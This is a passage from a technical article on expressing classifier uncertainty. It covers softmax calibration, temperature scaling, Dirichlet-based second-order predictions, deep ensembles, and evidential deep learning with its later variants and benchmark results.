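# Evidential Deep Learning and Other Alternatives to Softmax for Expressing Uncertainty

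## What a softmax output says about uncertainty and what it leaves out

Evidential deep learning is a family of uncertainty quantification methods that train a neural network to estimate how well founded its predictions are. It grew out of dissatisfaction with the softmax, the standard output layer of a classifier, which gives one probability per class. A softmax probability of one half may mean that the outcome is a toss-up or that the training data contained nothing like the input, and one cannot tell which from the number alone. Evidential methods replace this single distribution over classes, most often with a distribution over such distributions. Other methods keep the softmax and add a separate score, or train several networks and compare their predictions.

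### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits, which can be any real numbers. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These form a first-order distribution, meaning a single probability distribution over the classes. The largest probability serves as the network's confidence in its answer.

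Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where y is the class on the label. If the label names the first class in the example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. Although each label names only one class, this loss teaches the network about probabilities because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution. Suppose a certain kind of blurry photograph shows a wolf 70% of the time and a husky 30% of the time. A network that gives wolf a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A network that gives wolf 90% has an average loss of 0.765 nats, because its loss is much higher when the photograph shows a husky. In general, the expected loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence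 between the true and predicted distributions, which is zero only when the two are equal. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that the Brier score, the squared error between the probabilities and the label, is also a proper scoring rule.

Softmax can in principle produce correct probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would recover the true class frequencies for every kind of input. Real networks fall short of that, and even the true frequencies would leave out some information about uncertainty.

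### Calibration and its simplest repair

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its hit rate: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the n predictions:

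$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this on image and text classifiers and found errors of 4 to 10% in most cases. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for an old-fashioned five-layer one. The deep network was more accurate and much more overconfident. Their explanation starts from the loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by making its predictions more extreme, and a large network has plenty of room to do so. In one training run the cross-entropy on test data got worse while the test error went on falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was gaining accuracy at the expense of its probabilities.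 (Guo and colleagues also link miscalibration to particular design choices, such as weak regularisation, but say they cannot claim causality.)

Their fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the example above becomes 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The practitioner picks T after training, by minimising cross-entropy on held-out labelled data with the weights frozen. Dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more general correction, with a full matrix of parameters, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling has since become a standard reference point. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to newer model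 families, partly because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful predictions, though, because ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies. It is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions give no information about which class a particular input belongs to. Scaling with a single temperature can correct a network's average overconfidence on data like the held-out set, but it applies the same correction to familiar and unusual inputs.

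### Two kinds of uncertainty behind one number

Suppose you have tossed a coin ten thousand times and it came up heads half the time. You also have a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. You could reasonably give heads a probability of one half on the next toss of either coin. Your uncertainty about the first coin's next toss is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome, and another thousand tosses would not reduce it. Much of your uncertainty about the bent coin's next toss is epistemic, because you don't know the coin's bias and could learn it by tossing the coin many times.

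The same ambiguity arises in a classifier. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes data that form two overlapping clusters, one per class. If a network outputs 50/50 for a new point, the point may lie in the overlap, where the classes mix, or the network may not have learned how to classify points like it. A first-order distribution, which gives a single probability for each class, cannot distinguish these cases. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, defines the alternative, a second-order predictor, as a model that maps each input to a distribution over first-order distributions or to a set of them, known as a credal set.

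### The Dirichlet distribution and its link to softmax

The usual second-order distribution for K classes is the Dirichlet. It has K positive concentration parameters, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, and assigns to each vector of class probabilities $\pi$ the density

$$\text{Dir}(\pi;\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

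where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to real numbers. With three classes one can picture a triangle in which every point is a first-order distribution and every corner is certainty about one class. The Dirichlet spreads probability over the triangle. Its mean is $\alpha_k/S$ for class k, and the strength S controls how tightly the distribution packs around that mean. Dir(1,1,1) is completely flat. Dir(100,100,100) is a narrow heap at the centre.

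The parameters behave like counts. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard result that if a Dirichlet describes your beliefs and you then observe $N_k$ cases of each class $k$, Bayes' rule gives you another Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_k + N_k$. Someone who starts with Dir(1,1,1) and sees 99 cases of each class ends up with Dir(100,100,100). For the coins, Dir(1,1) could describe your beliefs about the bent one and Dir(5001,5001) your beliefs about the familiar one, though both have a mean of one half.

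Softmax fits into this picture directly. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, observe that if a network sets $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the mean of its Dirichlet is

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{S} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which is the softmax formula. One can therefore read any softmax classifier as a network that outputs a whole Dirichlet and shows its user only the mean. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, state this as a theorem: every softmax network is a simplified evidential classifier.

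The strength S of a standard softmax network does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because the cross-entropy loss does not constrain it. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give concentration parameters of 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, with a strength of 11.1. Adding 3 to every logit raises the parameters to 148.4, 54.6 and 20.1 and the strength to 223.1, but leaves the softmax probabilities and the cross-entropy unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is $p_k - 1$ for the labelled class and $p_k$ for the others. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss does not push all the logits up or down together. Malinin and Gales call the strength "degenerate" under standard cross-entropy training. Using S to measure epistemic uncertainty requires a different loss.

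The loss does not constrain the strength S, but a trained network still produces a particular S for each input, and that value can carry some information by accident. Hayta and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of short spoken commands by rejecting a plain softmax network's most uncertain clips until it was 99.9% accurate on the rest. When they used the entropy of the softmax output to choose which clips to reject, the network still classified 88.4% of all clips correctly. When they used the strength, the figure was 62.0% and varied widely between training runs. At a looser target of 99.0%, the strength worked nearly as well as entropy, with 95.5% of all clips classified correctly compared with 96.5%.

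### Splitting total uncertainty

Given a second-order distribution, one wants numbers for the two kinds of uncertainty. The common recipe uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and ln K for a uniform one. The entropy of the mean distribution stands for total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\pi]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi)\bigr]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y;\pi)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

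The expected entropy is the average entropy of first-order distributions drawn from the Dirichlet, and it is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The mutual information is how much learning the label y would reduce uncertainty about $\pi$, on average. It is large when these distributions differ from one another and zero when they coincide, so it serves as the epistemic part.

For a Dirichlet no sampling is necessary. Ulmer and colleagues give the closed form

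$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi)\bigr] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k + 1) - \psi(S + 1)\bigr)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For whole numbers, differences of ψ are short sums of fractions, and one can do the flat case by hand. With Dir(1,1,1) the expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. The mean is uniform, so the total is ln 3 = 1.099, and 0.265 remains for the mutual information. With Dir(100,100,100) the sum runs from 1/101 to 1/300 and comes to 1.095, which leaves 0.003.

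| | Dir(1,1,1) | Dir(100,100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Strength S | 3 | 300 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Expected entropy | 0.833 | 1.095 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.003 |

Of the quantities in the table, a softmax output gives only the mean and the total uncertainty. The rows that distinguish ignorance from knowing that the three classes are equally likely all depend on S, which a softmax output doesn't give.

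The split is somewhat suspect. Dir(1,1,1) represents a model that has seen no labels, yet the formula assigns three quarters of its uncertainty to the aleatoric side, even though the true distribution could be anything, including one with no randomness. The 0.833 is an average over all the distributions that are still possible under the Dirichlet, so it is a very uncertain estimate of the randomness in the world. Ulmer and colleagues report a similar published criticism, that a model's aleatoric uncertainty is itself highly uncertain early in training, so the additive split may be inaccurate. The mutual information remains useful for ranking inputs, but taking the expected entropy literally is risky where the mutual information is high.

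### Deep ensembles

The established way to get all these quantities, which doesn't use a Dirichlet, is to train several ordinary softmax networks and average their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the training data. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, but this made results worse, presumably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. An optional step, also training on slightly perturbed inputs, helped on some datasets and mattered less as the ensemble grew.

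Each member's output is one point in the triangle, so the ensemble is a small set of points, whereas the Dirichlet is a smooth density. The entropy split is the same, except that the average is taken over members instead of over the Dirichlet. Suppose two networks classify an input into two classes, and one gives 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 50/50, with a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Each member's entropy is 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If both networks had given 50/50, the total would have been the same and the mutual information zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by summing each member's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average, which equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members.

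Ensemble members tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs because different starting weights lead to solutions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Nothing forces them to disagree, however, and Malinin and Gales stress that this behaviour is hard to guarantee for large networks. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

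Ensembles usually improve the prediction as well. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes for every prediction. The training runs can proceed in parallel, so training need not take longer, but the total computation is five times as large. The extra memory and computation needed for each prediction make single-pass methods attractive, since they get both the prediction and its uncertainty from one run of one network. These methods have to be measured against a small ensemble, which anyone with enough computing power can use instead.

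### Two tests of an uncertainty score

Photographs don't come labeled with the correct epistemic uncertainty, so researchers judge uncertainty scores by how useful they are, mostly using two tests.

In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the uncertainty score should be higher on inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. To test this, one trains a network on a dataset such as CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and compares its scores on the CIFAR-10 test images with its scores on OOD images, such as photographs of house numbers. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen test image. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC can also measure how well the score detects errors, by comparing misclassified inputs with correctly classified ones.

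The baseline for both uses is the plain softmax confidence, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) put forward. That paper also warns that the softmax probability is misleading in isolation. It can still score well on AUROC, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked. A network that is 95% confident on foreign inputs and 99% confident on familiar ones separates them perfectly, even if 95% is far too high. The score also depends heavily on the choice of foreign data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published results for plain softmax that range from an AUROC of 0.776 for one CIFAR-10 comparison to 0.988 for handwritten digits against characters from other alphabets. Hofman and colleagues therefore report results for "near" OOD sets, which resemble the training data, separately from those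 for "far" ones.

Epistemic uncertainty is the natural score for this test, and an experiment by Malinin and Gales shows how total uncertainty can fail. They added heavy noise to the images in the digits task just mentioned, in both training and testing, so that even ordinary digits became ambiguous. The AUROC of the softmax entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584, close to guessing, because high entropy no longer distinguished a foreign character from a noisy digit. The AUROC of mutual information fell less, from 0.993 to 0.791. They computed mutual information with dropout, a relative of the ensemble that needs less compute and runs one network many times with random units switched off.

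A high AUROC is limited evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. It shows that the score separates two particular collections of data, but not that the score would shrink if the model were trained on more examples, as the definition of epistemic uncertainty requires.

Selective prediction lets the model abstain on its most uncertain inputs and measures how well it does on the rest. If a classifier makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 images and abstains on the 200 most uncertain, which contain 60 of the mistakes, its coverage is 80% and its error rate drops from 8% on all the images to 2.5% on those it keeps. More generally, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the share of inputs accepted. Varying the uncertainty threshold traces a curve, and the area under it gives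 a single score. Some papers plot error and others accuracy, against either coverage or the rejection rate.

The reject option is older than deep learning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces its modern theory to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, and its use in deep networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, who again used the maximum softmax probability as the score. Total uncertainty, which Hofman and colleagues use in their protocol, is the sensible score for deciding which cases to reject, because a prediction can be wrong either because the outcome is partly random or because the model has learned too little. A doctor reviewing the cases that a screening model declines to classify wants to see both kinds of case.

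The area under the curve reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty score, so a more accurate classifier has an advantage even if its uncertainty score is worthless. Very low coverage can also distort the area, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a variant that multiplies accuracy by coverage to reduce that bias. A good curve doesn't imply good calibration, because abstaining depends on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) observes that calibration research usually reports ECE without risk-coverage curves, while selective prediction research usually reports the curves without checking whether the confidences are accurate.

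### Early findings on overconfidence under shift

By 2019 there were many methods for estimating uncertainty but no large comparison of how they behaved when the data changed. Ovadia and colleagues ran one on images, text and advertising clicks. They compared plain softmax, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods, but no Dirichlet-based method. They corrupted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Corruption doesn't change an image's correct label, so they could still measure accuracy and calibration.

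Both got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling did well on clean and mildly corrupted images but less well on heavily corrupted ones. In the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, the calibration error was at least 28.8% for plain softmax, 18.0% after temperature scaling and 11.0% for the ensemble. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 16.4%, 12.9% and 5.3%. On the advertising data, however, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble's median error, 10.0%, was also no better than plain softmax's, although its Brier score was.

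The ensemble's advantage on images did not come simply from its size, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. The first five members provided most of the benefit. Most methods trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers when shown letters, which were outside the known classes. In a harder test, networks that had learned to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences were given a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did best there too, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

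## Evidential deep learning for classification

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed a way to make the strength S of a network's Dirichlet informative. The method, evidential deep learning (EDL), keeps the body of an ordinary classifier but changes its output layer and loss. It estimates uncertainty in a single forward pass and needs no OOD inputs during training.

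### Belief masses, evidence and vacuity

The output layer is based on two older theories, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic. Dempster-Shafer theory generalises Bayesian probability by letting you assign belief to sets of possible answers as well as to single answers. Belief assigned to the set of all possible answers means "I don't know". Subjective logic expresses these assignments as Dirichlet distributions. For K classes, it uses a belief mass $b_k$ for each class and one uncertainty mass u. All of these masses are non-negative, and they sum to one.

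EDL computes these masses from evidence. In place of softmax, the network ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its K outputs are the evidence $e_k$ for each class, and the rest follows:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The uncertainty mass $u$ is called the vacuity. With no evidence, the Dirichlet is flat and the vacuity is 1, and it falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. The predicted probability of a class is the Dirichlet mean $\alpha_k/S$, which equals $b_k + u/K$, the class's belief mass plus an equal share of the uncertainty.

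Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. Suppose the network assigns a belief mass of 0.8 to one class and none to the others, which leaves a vacuity of 0.2. The strength is then 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The Dirichlet has parameters (41, 1, …, 1), and its mean gives the favoured class a probability of 41/50 = 0.82 and each of the others 0.02.

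Vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence. If the network had split the 40 units evenly between two classes, the vacuity would still be 0.2, even though each class would have a probability of only 0.42. Conflicting evidence therefore shows up in the mean and not in the vacuity. The network produces the number 40 because its loss rewarded similar values in training, not because it counted 40 training examples.

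### Three losses

The loss has to compare a single class label, y, with a whole Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues derive three ways to do this.

One can ask how probable the label is under the Dirichlet. Averaging $\pi_y$ over all first-order distributions gives the mean, so the negative logarithm of this marginal likelihood is

$$L_{\text{ML}} = -\ln \int \pi_y\, \text{Dir}(\pi;\alpha)\, d\pi = -\ln\frac{\alpha_y}{S} = \ln S - \ln \alpha_y$$

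This loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the Dirichlet mean. It constrains S here, though it did not with softmax, because the 1 in every $\alpha_k$ stays fixed while the evidence grows. In a ten-class problem where only one class has evidence, that class needs 40 units of evidence to reach a mean of 0.82 and 890 to reach 0.99.

Alternatively, one can average the loss instead of the probability. The expected value of $\ln \pi_y$ under a Dirichlet is $\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(S)$, where ψ is again the digamma function, so the expected cross-entropy is

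$$L_{\text{CE}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \pi_y\bigr] = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$$

The third loss is the expected squared error. Write the label as a vector with $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, which gives

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi - y \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \hat p - y \rVert^2}_{\text{error of the mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S+1}\sum_{k} \hat p_k\,(1-\hat p_k)}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

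The first term is the Brier score of the mean, and the second adds up the variances of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet.

In the ten-class example, suppose the favoured class is correct. The marginal likelihood loss is ln(50/41) = 0.198. The expected cross-entropy is ψ(50) − ψ(41) = 1/41 + 1/42 + … + 1/49 = 0.201. For the squared error, the mean is off by 0.18 on the correct class and by 0.02 on each of the nine others, and the squares of these errors sum to 0.0360. The variances add 0.0064, for a total of 0.042. The table compares this case with two others and includes the penalty that Sensoy and colleagues add to the loss.

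| Output and label | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units for the correct class | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.042 | 0 |
| No evidence | 2.303 | 2.829 | 0.982 | 0 |
| 40 units for a wrong class | 3.912 | 4.479 | 1.642 | 13.4 |

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their trials, the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and trained less stably. They left the explanation to future work. They proved that for each class the variance term is smaller than the error term, so fitting the label takes priority over reducing the variance. They also proved that the error falls when evidence is added for the correct class or removed from the strongest wrong class.

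### The penalty on misleading evidence

These properties don't stop a network from producing evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes contain the same stroke. If only a few do, weakening the response to circles would raise the loss on the zeros more than it would lower the loss on the sixes, so the network continues to produce evidence for 0 when it sees those sixes.

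They therefore add a penalty that pulls such evidence towards zero. It takes the predicted parameters, resets the one for the correct class to 1, and measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from the flat one:

$$\lambda_t\, \text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr], \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = \begin{cases} 1 & k = y \\ \alpha_k & k \neq y \end{cases}$$

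The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. Without this gradual increase, the network could converge too early to a flat Dirichlet for difficult examples that it might later have learned to classify.

The table shows how much the penalty affects whether producing evidence reduces the loss. Suppose a network could produce either 40 units of evidence for its top class or none at all. Under the squared error alone, producing the 40 units gives a lower average loss if the top class is correct more than 41% of the time. With the full penalty, the top class has to be correct about 94% of the time. The penalty therefore largely determines when EDL indicates ignorance, and the designer chooses the penalty's weight.

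### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested EDL with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on two image tasks. They compared it with a plain softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian networks, which learn distributions over their weights. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, EDL classified 99.3% of test images correctly, and the other methods between 99.1% and 99.5%. On five classes of CIFAR-10 (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), EDL reached 83%, compared with 76% for plain softmax, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for both dropout and the best Bayesian network. In these figures, predictions with a vacuity of exactly 1 count as errors, although they could equally be treated as abstentions.

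In the OOD test, the digit networks classified images of letters from the notMNIST dataset, and the five-class networks classified images from the remaining CIFAR-10 classes. A good network should be close to maximally uncertain on all of these images. EDL came much closer to this than the other methods in both tests. In a smaller demonstration, an image of the digit 1 was gradually rotated. The softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, whereas EDL's class probabilities dropped and its uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees.

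They also attacked the networks with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to cause errors. They left out the ensemble, which had trained on such images. On the digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but remained confident when it was wrong. EDL was less accurate but became very uncertain about its wrong predictions.

Only EDL has a vacuity, so for a fair comparison Sensoy and colleagues scored every method by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. For EDL, these probabilities are the Dirichlet mean, a first-order distribution. The comparison shows that EDL training produces less confident probabilities on unfamiliar images, but not that vacuity adds anything to those probabilities. The entropy plots cover only unfamiliar images, so a network that was unsure about every image would also do well. Sensoy and colleagues tested vacuity separately by discarding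 EDL predictions whose vacuity was above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy on the remaining predictions rose to 100%, but they didn't run a comparable test on the other methods.

### Training examples that yield no gradient

EDL did much worse on harder datasets. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, report that an EDL network with ReLU outputs and the squared-error loss reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 points below a softmax network. They traced the problem to the output function. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is

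$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}\cdot\frac{d e_k}{d z_k}$$

A ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs. If all K logits for a training image are negative, the network produces no evidence, every derivative is zero, and the image has no effect on the weights. Pandey and Yu call this part of the output space the zero-evidence region. Vacuity is 1 there, which is sensible for an unfamiliar image, but these are also the images whose labels would be most useful for training. A softmax network doesn't have this problem, because when it gives the labelled class a probability near zero, the derivative for that class is close to −1, its largest possible magnitude.

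Smoother output functions such as softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, and the exponential, $e^z$, help because their slopes are positive everywhere, although both slopes shrink towards zero along with the evidence. The KL penalty can't move an example out of the zero-evidence region because it leaves out the correct class, and it can push more examples into that region by suppressing evidence for the other classes.

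Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, demonstrated the failure with four images of digits. They trained a LeNet with ReLU outputs and no KL penalty. It learned two of the images, but its evidence for the other two fell to nearly zero, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. A softmax network quickly learned all four.

The remedy in both papers is an extra term that raises the logit of the correct class when evidence is scarce. In the later version it is $-u\,z_y$ when $z_y$ is negative and zero otherwise, with the vacuity u acting as a weight. At zero evidence the derivative is −1, as it would be for a badly wrong softmax network, and it fades as evidence accumulates. Pandey and colleagues measured the following test accuracies (in %) with the marginal likelihood loss:

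| Dataset | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus with extra term | Exponential | Exponential with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from dropping ReLU. The extra term adds about half a point and hardly changes how well vacuity ranks the predictions. On the half of the CIFAR-100 test images with the lowest vacuity, the exponential network was 96.5% accurate without the term and 96.4% with it.

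The term matters much more when the KL penalty is strong. With a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, accuracy collapsed to 34.3% without the extra term but stayed around 70% with it. The collapsed network had a calibration error of only 1.6%, because its confidence was low on nearly all images and it was usually wrong. Adding the term raised the calibration error to 26.4%, because the network was then far more accurate than its probabilities implied. Leaving out the KL penalty isn't an easy solution either, since Pandey and colleagues found that vacuity then stayed low for nearly all test images, even when adversarial changes had ruined the accuracy.

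### Ambiguous images and Fisher weighting

A different problem arises when an image fits two classes but is labeled with only one, such as a 4 that could be a 9 or a photograph of a dog and a cat. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* that EDL penalizes evidence for the other class too heavily and so underestimates the ambiguity. The squared error gives every class the same weight, which is equivalent to assuming that labels have the same variance around the true probabilities for each class.

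Their method, I-EDL, varies the weights using Fisher information, which measures how much a draw from the Dirichlet would reveal about each of its parameters. For a Dirichlet the Fisher information matrix is

$$\mathcal{I}(\alpha) = \text{diag}\bigl(\psi'(\alpha_1),\dots,\psi'(\alpha_K)\bigr) - \psi'(S)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

where ψ′, the trigamma function, is the derivative of the digamma function and **1** is a column of ones. I-EDL multiplies each class's term in the squared error by $\psi'(\alpha_k)$, which falls as evidence grows. In the ten-class example, the class with 40 units gets a weight of 0.025 and each class without evidence gets 1.645. If the label names one of the latter, almost the whole loss comes from the evidence missing for that class, and hardly any from the 40 units for the other. The network can reduce its loss by adding evidence for the labelled class without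 erasing what it has for the competitor. Since this also weakens the pressure against large amounts of evidence, I-EDL adds a second term, the negative log-determinant of the matrix, which grows as evidence accumulates. It keeps the KL penalty.

Deng and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from EDL's 83.6% to 89.2%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR, a measure similar to AUROC that also depends on the proportions of the two kinds of image) rose from 0.791 to 0.830 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. They also tested few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns new classes from a handful of examples. With five classes and five examples of each, EDL's AUPR for OOD detection was 0.765. The determinant term alone raised it to 0.797, the weights alone to 0.818, and both to 0.825.

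The CIFAR-10 results have not replicated well. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) reran several methods under the same training settings. EDL and I-EDL had similar accuracy (88.5% and 88.4%) and similar average AUPR over six OOD datasets (0.823 and 0.820). I-EDL still did better than EDL on house numbers but worse on three of the other five datasets. Much of the original gap may have come from a poorly trained EDL baseline.

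### Removing parts of the original method

Chen and colleagues went in the other direction and asked how much of EDL one could take out. They question three parts of it.

Subjective logic allows any positive constant c in place of the 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, so that $\alpha_k = e_k + c$ and the vacuity becomes $cK/S$. Fixing c at 1 can give surprisingly low probabilities when there are many classes. If a network with 100 classes has 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest, it gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about one half. With c = 0.1 the probability would be 0.91. A larger c makes the predicted probabilities depend more on the amount of evidence and less on how it divides among the classes. Chen and colleagues choose c on held-out data, which gave 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

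They also object to the variance term in the squared error. The term reaches zero only when evidence is infinite, so it encourages overconfidence. It also pushes the second-order distribution towards a single point, which works against the distribution's purpose. Removing the term reduces this pressure but doesn't eliminate it, because the mean also needs infinite evidence to match a label of exactly 1.

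Finally, they criticize the KL penalty. Sensoy and colleagues introduced it for examples the network cannot classify correctly, but it acts on every training example, including those the network already gets right. A badly written 3 that looks like an 8 should produce some evidence for 8, but the penalty pushes that evidence to zero.

R-EDL, their earlier method, makes c adjustable and drops the variance term. Re-EDL also drops the KL penalty. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with the average evidence per image and the average AUPR over the six OOD datasets.

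| Method | Evidence for the correct class | Evidence for wrong classes | Evidence on OOD images | Accuracy (%) | OOD AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 283 | 1.7 | 29 | 88.5 | 0.823 |
| EDL without KL penalty | 1,123 | 49 | 471 | 90.2 | 0.845 |
| R-EDL | 70 | 0.6 | 10 | 90.1 | 0.837 |
| Re-EDL | 830 | 32 | 302 | 90.1 | 0.855 |

Removing the KL penalty improves OOD detection, but vacuity can no longer be taken literally. An OOD image with 29 units of evidence under EDL has a vacuity of about 0.26. With 302 units under Re-EDL, its vacuity is about 0.03, which taken literally means that the network has nearly all the evidence it needs about a kind of image it has never seen. Vacuity still separates OOD images from familiar ones, because familiar ones get even more evidence, but you would have to choose a threshold from data and couldn't treat a vacuity near 1 as the sign of an unfamiliar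 input.

The penalty is useful in some settings. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R-EDL classified the images and detected the noise better than Re-EDL did. In few-shot learning, neither method was consistently better.

With all three parts gone, Re-EDL is close to an ordinary classifier. Its loss is the Brier score of the Dirichlet mean, and its predicted probabilities are

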